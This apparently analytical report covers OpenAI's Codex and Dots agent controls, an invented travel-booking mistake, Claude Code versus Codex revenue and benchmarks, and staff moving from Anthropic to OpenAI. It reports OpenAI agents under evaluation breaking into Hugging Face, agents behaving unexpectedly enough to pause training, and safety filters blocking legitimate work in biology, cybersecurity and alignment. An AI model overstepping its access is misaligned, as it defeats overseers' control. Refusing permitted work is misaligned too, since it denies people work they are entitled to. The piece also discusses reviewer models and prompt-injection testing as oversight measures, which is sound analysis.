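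A programmer who is watching can interrupt Codex or switch it to read-only mode. OpenAI advises programmers to start on a separate branch with no unsaved changes and to commit often, so that they can undo Codex's work. By default, the sandbox also stops Codex from writing to the folder where Git keeps the project's history. This is sensible, because an agent that damaged the history could make its mistakes impossible to undo. However, Git can't reverse actions outside the project, such as sending a message to a customer or deleting data from a live database.

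In a company, the person using an agent may not be the one who chose its limits. OpenAI (2026) describes how it manages Codex for its own employees, who can't turn off the sandbox. Its network rules allow some sites, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. ChatGPT also has workspace agents, which employees build for their organisation. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that by default these need human approval before they change anything, but that an agent's author, who may be a colleague of the person using it, can alter this.

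### A business trip

Suppose a self-employed consultant in Boston asks her dot to arrange and pay for a trip to Chicago to meet a client on 14 January, spending less than $900. She has a Pro subscription and has connected her calendar and email. The controls in this invented example are the ones OpenAI describes.

With access to both accounts, the dot can find the time and address of the meeting and a recent email in which the client asks to move the meeting to the 15th. In this example, it overlooks the email and relies on the calendar.

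The dot compares flights and hotels without asking. It finds a flight for $310 and two nights in a hotel for $380, a total of $690. The consultant checks the items and the total, picks a card and scans her face. If the airline's website blocks AI agents, as some companies' sites do, she has to book the flight herself. The dot may also write to the client to confirm the 14th, but only if she has allowed it to.

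The payment step shows her the price, but it may not show the client's email or the refundable ticket that the dot rejected because it cost $110 more. To catch the mistake, she would have to go back through her inbox, which is part of the work she wanted to hand over.

Her best chance to stop the trip is before she approves the payment. Once the airline has her money, stopping the dot makes no difference. She may be able to change the flight, depending on the ticket. OpenAI says the wallet preserves her card's protections for eligible disputes, which should help if the hotel charges her twice. Those protections probably won't help with the wrong date, since she approved the booking and the airline is ready to fly her.

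OpenAI's strongest control therefore comes at payment, after the dot has made its mistake. A Custom Rule requiring the dot to show her the latest message about any meeting before booking would be more useful here, but she would have to think of it beforehand.

### When the agent knows more than the user

The trip illustrates a serious objection to approvals. The consultant's face scan proves that she agreed, but she may not have known enough to judge, because she had looked at a short summary, while the dot had searched her accounts and compared dozens of options.

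OpenAI accepts part of this objection. In summarising the company's case for Auto-review, Claw Times describes the same approval fatigue that Anthropic cited when it changed Claude Code's default. Some users also write overly permissive rules or give Codex full access. OpenAI also writes that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to ask permission to open a website.

OpenAI reduces approval prompts with a sandbox, which makes many of them unnecessary, and a second model, which answers most of the rest. Claw Times gives OpenAI's estimate that Auto-review interrupts users about 200 times less often than the default. That figure measures convenience rather than the quality of the reviewer's decisions, since a reviewer that approved everything would interrupt users even less.

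Unlike a tired person, a second model can read a long command as carefully at midnight as in the morning. But it is better suited to recognising a dangerous action than to predicting whether the consultant would pay $110 for a refundable ticket, so she may still get a trip she didn't want even if the model prevents every leak and destructive deletion.

Tara Seshan, who leads product work on Codex and ChatGPT Work, has a more promising answer, which is to show users the agent's sources, citations and intermediate work. In an August interview summarised in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI产品负责人谈AI“第三时代*, she argues that people who use agents for office work need to see this material because they can't test a financial analysis as they would test code. The consultant would have had a much better chance of noticing the conflict if her dot had displayed the email or calendar entry behind each date.

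This only helps people who look. Custom Rules may have a similar weakness. Requiring a dot to ask first does little good if its owner says yes out of habit, as Yan's experiment suggests many would.

### Work that nobody watches

Dots act while their owners are asleep or busy, so they also raise the same worry about supervision as Wu's idea of proactive agents at Anthropic. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) describes setting one up for his business and struggling at first to find anything new in it. After a few days, he began to see the difference as a move from conversations to responsibilities. The user decides when to start or return to a conversation, but a dot with a responsibility can start work at any hour.

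OpenAI's approvals work well for large decisions. A dot that finds a cheap flight overnight can't use the wallet until its owner approves the purchase. Approvals are less effective for small actions the owner has already allowed, such as moving a meeting, filing a message or correcting a shared document. Each may be harmless, but there could be hundreds after a week, and nobody is likely to read them all.

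OpenAI may also loosen the protection for purchases. Steele reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time and that its eventual goal is to give agents more control. This might work well for a weekly grocery order with a spending limit, but for the Chicago trip it would remove the only point at which the agent was certain to ask the consultant.

Some consequences fall on people who never agreed to use an agent. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International criticised an earlier OpenAI agent that came with the same promise of constant control, and asked what would happen to the data of a user's family or employer when the agent read the user's email. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI створює агентів штучного інтелекту вже для будь-чого*, reports a TechCrunch interview with Andrew Ambrosino, the lead engineer of OpenAI's desktop app, who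 has given the app, which includes ChatGPT Work, access to his email, Slack and phone. Ambrosino accepts that it might put something from a private message into a document, and says this has not yet caused him trouble. The person who sent the message has had no say in that risk.

Early reviewers have mostly found Dots useful. Voorhees writes in *OpenAI’s Dots* that he used his dot more and more in the days after the launch. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* reports that a dot spotted something its reviewer had completely missed, which is the best argument for an agent that doesn't wait for instructions.

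A few good days are weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail. A tester could measure this by hiding instructions in emails, giving a dot rules that conflict with its task, and counting how often it oversteps. No independent test of this kind seems to be public for Dots. Outsiders can examine Codex more closely because its open-source code includes the reviewer's default policy, but they can't tell from the policy how reliably a model applies it.

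### Control over a product and control over a model

Customers use all of these controls to decide what an agent may do in their own accounts and projects. OpenAI also has to control its models while it trains and tests them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described in August. Customer settings could not have stopped those agents, because their task did not come from a customer.

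OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's side of this work, including isolating models during research and monitoring them once employees start using them. In September, OpenAI also proposed rules for training its most advanced models. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a team would have to argue in writing that a training run is safe, and a colleague would write a report looking for flaws in the argument. Several senior leaders would each have a veto. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert.

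OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) says the company had just paused training of its newest model after reports of agents behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI was also talking to outside organisations that could assess its models' safety, according to *OpenAI Recruits External Watchdogs to Police AI Risk* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Customers depend on this work because a permission setting does little good if a model can get around it. But even if the work succeeds, it would not settle the five questions, because a perfectly obedient model could still book the consultant's flight for the wrong day.

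### Wu's part so far

Wu was still working for Anthropic when OpenAI launched Dots. ChatGPT Wallet came out nine days after she announced her new job, so she is unlikely to have had much influence on its design. Chaya Nayak, OpenAI's product lead for monetization and payments, spoke for the wallet in the press, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Wu had been at OpenAI for about a month at most when it brought Dots to Plus subscribers, and no public source credits her with any part of that release.

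She has apparently said nothing more publicly about user control since her announcement. Her record at Anthropic is a limited guide to what she might do. She led product work on Claude Code when it stopped asking most users to approve each action, and she described that change in her farewell post without a sign of regret. She may therefore be comfortable with fewer approval prompts at OpenAI too, if something else keeps the agent within its limits.

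## Claude Code and Codex compared in late 2026

When Wu moved to OpenAI, the company had far more users than Anthropic but was earning considerably less. Their coding agents were harder to compare because Anthropic had last published revenue for Claude Code in February, and OpenAI's latest user figure combined Codex with another product.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

AI companies often report run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period's sales up to a full year. When Anthropic's run-rate passed $47 billion earlier in 2026, SiliconANGLE pointed out that this amounted to $11.75 billion a quarter. A fast-growing company's run-rate is much higher than its revenue so far. Anthropic's run-rate had reached about $65 billion by the end of July, but its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion.

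Anthropic and OpenAI also calculate run-rate differently, according to *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026). No accounting rule sets the method, so a company could multiply its latest month's revenue by twelve or its latest four weeks' revenue by thirteen. If it sells through a cloud provider, it could count everything the customer pays or only its own share. Earned revenue is safer to compare, though the treatment of cloud sales can affect that too.

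User numbers have a different weakness. A weekly user is normally anyone who used a product at least once that week, so a student who asks Codex one question counts as much as an engineer who runs eight agents every day, although the engineer's employer may pay hundreds of times more.

### Claude Code's revenue

Claude Code's run-rate revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18% of the $14 billion Anthropic reported for the whole company that month. iFeng reports that since the start of the year, Claude Code's run-rate revenue had more than doubled, its weekly users had doubled and its business subscriptions had quadrupled. Anthropic does not seem to have published the number of weekly users, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's.

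The IPO prospectus, which Anthropic filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November, has no newer revenue figure for Claude Code. Outside estimates in Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) put Claude Code's run-rate at over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion in June.

Growth then slowed sharply. Weekly estimates by TickerTrends, a data-tracking platform, rose from $14.26 billion on 6 July to only $15.12 billion on 10 August, according to DoNews' reprint (2026) of the article. TickerTrends calculated that Claude Code had grown by 5.2% over four weeks and Codex by 20.8%. According to the article, growth slowed because the developers who were easiest to win over had already signed up.

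That is believable, but the comparison is less dramatic than it looks. Most of Claude Code's 5.2% came from a single week in August, so the estimate could easily have been 2% a week earlier or 8% a week later. A smaller product can also grow faster while adding less revenue. Claude Code added about $740 million to its run-rate in those four weeks. If the 20.8% also refers to revenue, Codex would have needed a run-rate of about $3.6 billion to add as much, and OpenAI has not said whether Codex's was that high.

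### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Allowing for rounding, this and the $16.3 billion for the first half, which Franzen (2026) took from the original filing in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, add up to the $33.2 billion that TMTPost gives for the first nine months.

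Huxiu puts second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter and rose by a little under half in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) treats the third-quarter rise as a slowdown, which it was for Anthropic, though it would be fast growth for most companies.

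Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, largely because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but Sacra calculates that $21.9 billion of this came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

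Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI that quarter. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists several possible causes: users disliked some of the Claude Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and customers worried about how long Anthropic kept their data when they used its Fable models. He also mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If the summer explanation is right, some of Claude Code's slowdown was unrelated to Codex.

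According to TMTPost, the prospectus also shows that people on the Claude Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 per person a month in the third quarter. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan, ranked by spending, averaged about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 per person a month.

Anthropic's comparison sets the heaviest Claude Code users against the average colleague without it, so it does not show that a typical user spends 20 times as much. If the top 5% of users spent $1,500 each and the other 95% spent $100, the average would be $170, a little over twice the $75 average for colleagues without Claude Code. The true average for users could be much higher, but the comparison does not include it.

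Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated in a small share of its customers. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September. They accounted for 74% of revenue, or $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers spent roughly $230 each. Anthropic would therefore lose far more revenue if a few hundred large companies switched to Codex than if a million individual subscribers left.

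Cowork was at an earlier stage. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". But Cowork had an easier start, because Anthropic could offer it to the many customers Claude Code had helped to attract. The low spending by people who don't code suggests that Cowork's revenue was not yet comparable to Claude Code's.

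### What OpenAI's user figures count

OpenAI said in June that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% were analysts, marketers, designers, researchers and other non-developers, which leaves around 4 million developers. On 29 September the company announced more than 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined.

The number of users grew sevenfold from June to September, but the September figure of 35 million includes users of ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July. OpenAI has not published how many people used only ChatGPT Work. Codex use would have doubled if 25 million did, and grown fivefold if 10 million did.

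Huxiu reports that Sottiaux announced in August that Codex had passed 20 million weekly users. Internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for the company's coding and work agents combined. Both figures can be accurate only if hardly anyone used ChatGPT Work without also using Codex. More likely, Sottiaux was using "Codex" to mean both products, since OpenAI had also counted them together when it celebrated passing 6 million and then 10 million users in July.

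Even on the most cautious reading, OpenAI's agents were spreading quickly, and the company could offer them to its existing users. In August, OpenAI (2026) said its products reached more than a billion people a week and more than two million businesses, so the 35 million agent users were only about 3% of its audience. Designing an easier way for the other 97% to start using an agent is a product manager's job, and it could matter more to OpenAI than winning over Claude Code's programmers.

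OpenAI has been slower to turn its audience into revenue. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against Anthropic's $11.6 billion. Huxiu says this was the first quarter in which Anthropic's revenue was higher. OpenAI's revenue run-rate was over $40 billion at the end of July and flat at $50 billion at the end of November, according to Pritchard's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting for the later figure. Four quarters like Anthropic's third would bring in $68 billion, and differences in how the figures are calculated would not easily explain the gap between that and OpenAI's $50 billion.

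Business customers were becoming more important to OpenAI. The run-rate of its business sales rose by about 50% in part of the third quarter, compared with 35% for the whole company, according to CNBC figures relayed by Huxiu. In November, Brockman said that businesses supplied over half of revenue, which would be more than $25 billion a year at a $50 billion run-rate. How much of that came from Codex is unknown, and Huxiu notes that there is no public data on how many Codex users become high-paying corporate customers.

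### What businesses spend on coding

Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). Two companies took 70% of this. One had more than half of the market, so the other had less than 20%.

The leader is very probably Anthropic, given its lead in revenue and the size of Claude Code. But more than half of $34 billion is over $17 billion, which is hard to reconcile with TickerTrends' estimates. Those add up to roughly $5 billion in revenue for Claude Code by mid-August. To reach $17 billion by the end of the year, Claude Code would have had to average about twice its early-August monthly revenue from then on.

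Perhaps sales did take off in the autumn. The spending data might also include spending on Claude models through other companies' tools, such as Cursor, which would count towards Anthropic's coding business but not towards Claude Code. Either way, the data is better evidence that Anthropic was well ahead in selling to businesses than of the size of its lead. It also doesn't show which agent more programmers use, because a company with higher prices or heavier users can lead in spending with fewer customers.

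### How the models did on real work

The model limits how well an agent can perform, but the software around it and the permission settings also matter. Researchers have tested the newest models on professional tasks, but the scores measure only one part of Claude Code or Codex. The same model may serve several products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, announces both models for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the developer interface.

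The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find background information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff, using a rubric listing what good work should include. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

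Both companies then released new models, and Epoch repeated the exercise. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

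A 17-point lead is large, but it comes from a small number of tasks. If Epoch used 11 tasks again, the whole gap could come from two that one model did well and the other failed almost completely. The tasks also reflect one research organisation's work, which is closer to Cowork's market than to Claude Code's.

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, got the opposite ranking with a broader test called GDPx. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The test has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design, cybersecurity and software engineering, and 14 specialised companies helped write them. The scores are low because the tasks are difficult.

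The gap between them amounts to about six tasks, which could be luck. Safety filters, which sometimes block work in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, also lowered both models' scores. OpenAI still came first when Kan and colleagues left out those three fields and gave partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI's models gave better results for the money, while Fable 5.2 was "smart but expensive".

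The most relevant result for comparing coding agents is that Kan and colleagues judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be bad at software engineering despite its overall lead. Epoch found a similar pattern in the previous pair of models. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

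| Test | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's work tasks, October | Fable 5.1: 65% | GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
| Epoch's work tasks, November | Fable 5.2: 82% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |
| GDPx, November | Fable 5.2: 16.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3% |
| Epoch's index, software engineering | Fable 5.1: 167 | GPT-6 Astra: 164 |

Small differences on the index need caution. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart were giving Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, two points higher than in Lee's comparison. That change was as large as the earlier gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

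Rankings also changed within weeks. When SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 1 November, two days after Wu's last working day at Anthropic, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 12%. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken it. Wu is unlikely to have chosen between the companies because of a lasting difference in their models, since none was apparent.

### Who was ahead, and whether the products were becoming alike

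Anthropic was ahead on revenue and almost certainly on business spending on coding. Its models also had a modest but fairly consistent lead in software engineering, though tests of professional work in general gave conflicting results. OpenAI had a much larger total audience, and its agents were probably gaining users faster. Nobody has published comparable numbers of people who use Claude Code and Codex for programming, so it is unclear which coding agent was more popular.

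The products were becoming more alike, as both companies combined their agents with their chatbots and let a second model approve some actions in place of the user.

Huxiu emphasises that Anthropic started with programmers and OpenAI with a general audience. This difference still affected the products in November. OpenAI had put its coding agent in the same desktop app as its chatbot, whereas Anthropic had merged Cowork with chat but kept Claude Code as a separate product.

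Anthropic and OpenAI differed more in their customers than in their products. Anthropic earned most of its revenue from about 12,000 large customers, many of which employ people who can check an agent's code. OpenAI was trying to bring agents to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had used a chatbot but never an agent.

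## Staff moves between Anthropic and OpenAI

Wu was one of at least three people from Anthropic who announced new jobs at OpenAI in November 2026. Two of her colleagues on Claude Code published farewells a week before her last working day, and one of them later joined her.

### Who left in October and November

Thariq Shihipar was the first to leave. He was an engineer who designed tools for Claude Code's model to use, including AskUserQuestion, which lets Claude pause during a task to ask the user what they want. EconoTimes' *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year* (2026) reports that he announced his departure on 24 October. He planned to take a break and did not name his next employer. He praised Anthropic's mission, said he trusted his colleagues to lead it, and listed four of them to follow for news about Claude Code.

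Wu was one of the four, and she had less than a week left at the company. Shihipar may not have known that, or he may have known and not said so. The list is weak evidence that they did not plan their departures together.

Anthony Morris, who created Claude Code's desktop version, published his farewell within a day of Shihipar's, according to 新智元's *Claude Code桌面之父官宣离职，从高中辍学逆袭AI之巅* (2026). Both farewells were public by the time that article appeared at 15:35 on Saturday, California time. Morris dropped out of high school in 2008 and taught himself to program while working in IT support. The desktop app was updated on 14 October, ten days before he left, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Code Desktop Developer Anthony Morris Says He Has Left Anthropic* (2026).

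Austin Lau was Anthropic's first employee in growth marketing, which involves attracting new users and measuring which methods succeed. He promoted Claude Code to developers. 爱范儿's *Claude Code 灵魂人物，开始反思 Vibe Coding 的未来了* (2026) reports that he announced his new job on the Codex growth marketing team on the same day that Wu announced her move.

| Person | Work at Anthropic | Departure | Next employer |
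|---|---|---|---|
| Thariq Shihipar | Tools for Claude Code | Farewell on 24 October | OpenAI, announced by 25 November |
| Anthony Morris | Claude Code desktop app | Farewell on 24 October | OpenAI, according to one leaker |
| Cat Wu | Product management | Last day 30 October | OpenAI, announced 4 November |
| Austin Lau | Growth marketing | Date not public | OpenAI, announced about 4 November |

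These dates are in Pacific time. Sina dates Shihipar's OpenAI announcement to 26 November, but it published its article on the evening of 25 November in California.

Morris's move to OpenAI is still a rumour. On 18 November a leaker who posts as Arfur Grok wrote that Morris had joined the company, but nine days later 爱范儿 noted that Morris himself had announced nothing. The move would be unsurprising, since his colleagues had just made it.

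Reports give different totals because they count different things. On 5 November, TMTPost counted three people who had left the Claude Code team (Wu, Morris and Shihipar), whatever they planned to do next. At the end of the month, Sina counted two who had announced moves to OpenAI, leaving out Lau, who worked in marketing. 爱范儿 counted four at OpenAI by including both Lau and Morris. Longer lists of departures add Sunil Shah or the designer Jenny Wen. Including marketing staff, three people announced moves to OpenAI: Wu, Lau and Shihipar.

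爱范儿 also writes that OpenAI had acquired a ready-made Claude Code team. This is an exaggeration even if the rumour about Morris is true, because Cherny, the technical lead, stayed at Anthropic, and a product manager, two engineers and a marketer are a small part of the staff behind a product of that size.

### Moves in the other direction

For most of Anthropic's history, the well-known moves were from OpenAI to Anthropic, beginning with its founders. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on keeping very powerful AI under control, resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic within weeks.

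John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and to return to hands-on technical work. He left after about six months and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

Anthropic's recruits in 2026 included Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Clive Chan, who had worked on OpenAI's chips. Karpathy had left OpenAI two years earlier, so his move was not a direct loss to OpenAI. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI employees had already joined Anthropic by July.

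Leike and Schulman were researchers and Chan worked on hardware, while Wu, Shihipar and Lau built or sold a product. OpenAI's November recruits fit its effort to bring agents to a mass audience, but they provide little evidence of whether it had become more attractive to researchers.

### How common the moves are

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Wu, Shihipar, Morris, Lau, Wen and Shah make up about one in 900 of them. Even at a low attrition rate of 5% a year, about 22 people would leave Anthropic in an average month.

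One team could have a problem that the company-wide rate doesn't show. Anthropic has not published the size of the Claude Code team, but if it had 100 members and five left within five weeks, half the team would be gone in a year at that pace. Losing a head of product also matters more than losing a typical team member.

The best-known public data on moves between the companies dates from May 2025 and comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through sources such as professional profiles. SignalFire found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. It also found that about 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

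Those figures are too old to describe the autumn of 2026. When they were collected, Anthropic was much smaller, and few of its employees had been there long enough to count towards a two-year rate. People also update their profiles late or not at all. Still, eight to one is a large gap, and three announcements in a month are not enough to show that it has closed. Showing that would require a count of everyone who moved in either direction over the same period, and no such count for late 2026 is public.

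A former employee's impression agrees with the older data. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter, in November. In it he writes, "Not many people leave Anthropic" (Zarkesh, 2026). The letter criticises the company, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it.

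Journalists nevertheless expected more departures. On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's IPO, The Information published Palazzolo's newsletter *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* The reasoning was that many employees had just become rich on paper and could afford to leave.

### What the IPO did to employees' shares

Wu, Shihipar and Morris all left before the IPO, but they would normally have kept the shares they had already earned, so they did not need to be employed on 19 November to benefit from it. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, puts the average employee's stake at over $40 million.

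The average is also misleading. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If all 2,800 were current staff, almost half the company held less than $10 million, and the early employees pulled the average far above the typical employee's stake. Wu joined when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its 2026 valuation, so her undisclosed stake could be well above $10 million.

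The prospectus treated former employees much like current ones. Large shareholders and staff usually agree to a lock-up, a period after an IPO in which they may not sell their shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains that Anthropic's current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up shares from the first day of trading.

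MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the dates from the final prospectus:

| Date | Shares that could be sold for the first time |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, all from the group above |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
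| After the results for 2026 | About 1.7 billion |

The later rows include outside investors' shares. More shares become available for sale after each set of quarterly results until none are locked up. The restrictions cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that Anthropic may still have to issue, so only about a tenth could be sold by 2 February.

If the 10% limit applied equally to each person, an engineer leaving in October with 100,000 shares could have sold 10,000 of them on the first day, worth about $970,000 at the closing price of $97.17, and would have had to keep the other 90,000. By the close on 24 November, the price had fallen to $81.91, reducing the value of those 90,000 shares by almost $1.4 million. By early December, the price had recovered to well above the offer price of $83.

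People who kept Anthropic shares when they moved to OpenAI still had a financial stake in Anthropic. If Wu kept a large holding, a successful product at OpenAI could reduce its value. Technology companies often have rules for employees who own part of a competitor, but OpenAI has not said what it arranged for her.

### Did the IPO decide when they left?

Employees who left gave up their unearned shares. Technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years, with nothing until the end of the first year and a small portion every month or quarter after that. On those terms, someone who joined in August 2024 and left at the end of October 2026 would have earned 26 of 48 monthly portions, or 54% of the original grant. Staying three more weeks, until the IPO, would have added about one portion, or 2%.

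Under a schedule like this, leaving just before the IPO costs hardly more than leaving just after it. The bigger decision is whether to give up the remaining 46%, which OpenAI could make up for with its own shares. Anthropic's terms for Wu, Morris and Shihipar are not public, but it would be very surprising for three experienced people to leave within a week of each other if leaving before 19 November meant losing everything.

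Stock options could have made the date matter more. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and many companies give departing employees 90 days to use it. Cameron reports that Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91. Someone with 100,000 options at that price would have had to pay $291,000 for shares worth $8.3 million at the IPO price.

If Anthropic's options had to be exercised within 90 days of leaving, a person who left on 30 October could wait until 28 January. They could see how the shares traded before paying, and perhaps sell some to cover the cost. Someone who left in July would have had to pay, and possibly owe tax, with no public market for the shares. An employee who already wanted to go would therefore have had a reason to wait until the IPO was close, which fits a departure in late October better than one in the summer.

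Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, two days after Shihipar and Morris, the first two to leave, said goodbye. Its publication therefore did not prompt their departures, though employees must have known that an IPO was coming.

According to the filing, Anthropic planned to issue Class E shares after the IPO to employees other than the founders. People who left early would miss out on them, but the shares carry votes "only on certain limited matters" and no right to any money, so they were a small reason to stay.

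OpenAI was also preparing an IPO, which may have mattered more, because someone who joins a company before it lists can receive shares at the earlier valuation. An employee who had already earned half of a very valuable grant at Anthropic might reasonably have started on a second one at OpenAI. This is speculation about motive, but it fits the dates at least as well as the idea that people were rushing to cash in.

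### Tiredness and a larger audience

There is direct evidence of strain for only one of the people who left, Shihipar. According to EconoTimes, he said in his farewell that the job was the most enjoyable he had had and at times the most stressful. He announced a new job about a month later. It would not be surprising if others were tired too, given how fast the Claude Code team released features.

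Tiredness is a much weaker explanation for Wu's move. She announced her new job five days after her last working day, and it was at least as demanding as the old one. OpenAI has not given her start date, so she may have taken time off first.

Both Wu and Shihipar mentioned the size of OpenAI's audience. Sina reports that Shihipar was looking forward to building products for more than a billion people. He thought much work remained in bringing AI to the world and that he could contribute most at OpenAI. He was proud of his time at Anthropic, expected both companies to play important roles, and called the movement of people and ideas one of Silicon Valley's strengths.

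The reason is a good one for people who design products, although new employees generally praise their employer and the phrase about a billion people may come from OpenAI's recruiters. Wu had spent more than a year making an agent usable, first by programmers and then by office workers. The next step was to make one for everybody, and OpenAI already had the users.

OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users when Wu chose Anthropic in 2024. By 2026 it was offering them agents such as Dots, so it had more need of people who knew how to build such products. This change helps explain the timing of Wu's move, which the audience alone does not.

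Morris gave a similar reason for making the desktop app. 新智元 quotes him as saying he believes everyone can become a creator. That belief would be equally consistent with a job at OpenAI or a company of his own.

### Would a believer in safety switch?

After Shihipar's announcement, a social media user told him that someone who truly believed in safe AI would not have changed employers, and that he had done it for the money. In 爱范儿's paraphrase, Shihipar replied that he believed in a race to the top and that one company's dominance would be good for nobody. The outlet dismissed this as polished public relations.

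Anthropic's leaders have long used the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that one company can adopt a safer practice and put pressure on its rivals to do the same, because customers, governments and job applicants begin to expect it. For example, Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger models to stricter safeguards. OpenAI released a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order of events fits the theory, though governments were asking all three companies for such policies at the time.

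Shihipar was thus defending his departure with a theory that Anthropic had used to justify its existence. The theory only works if at least two strong companies take safety seriously. An engineer who has become convinced at one of them that certain habits work may do more good by taking those habits to another, where fewer people have them.

The user's accusation assumes that Anthropic is the safer company, and some evidence supports that assumption. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls this the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. A merger can bring safety staff closer to the people who train the models, but it can also leave the company without a senior person whose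 only job is to raise objections.

Mowshowitz (2026), an outside critic, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has built "a relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". He adds that the best of the alternatives can still fall short of what the situation requires. On that view, someone who cares about safety has a reason to prefer Anthropic, but not a very strong reason to stay there for life.

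Zarkesh goes further. He believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects altruistic people, and he thinks this is part of the problem, because employees who are convinced that the world is better off with Anthropic in the lead more easily accept compromises that keep it there. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

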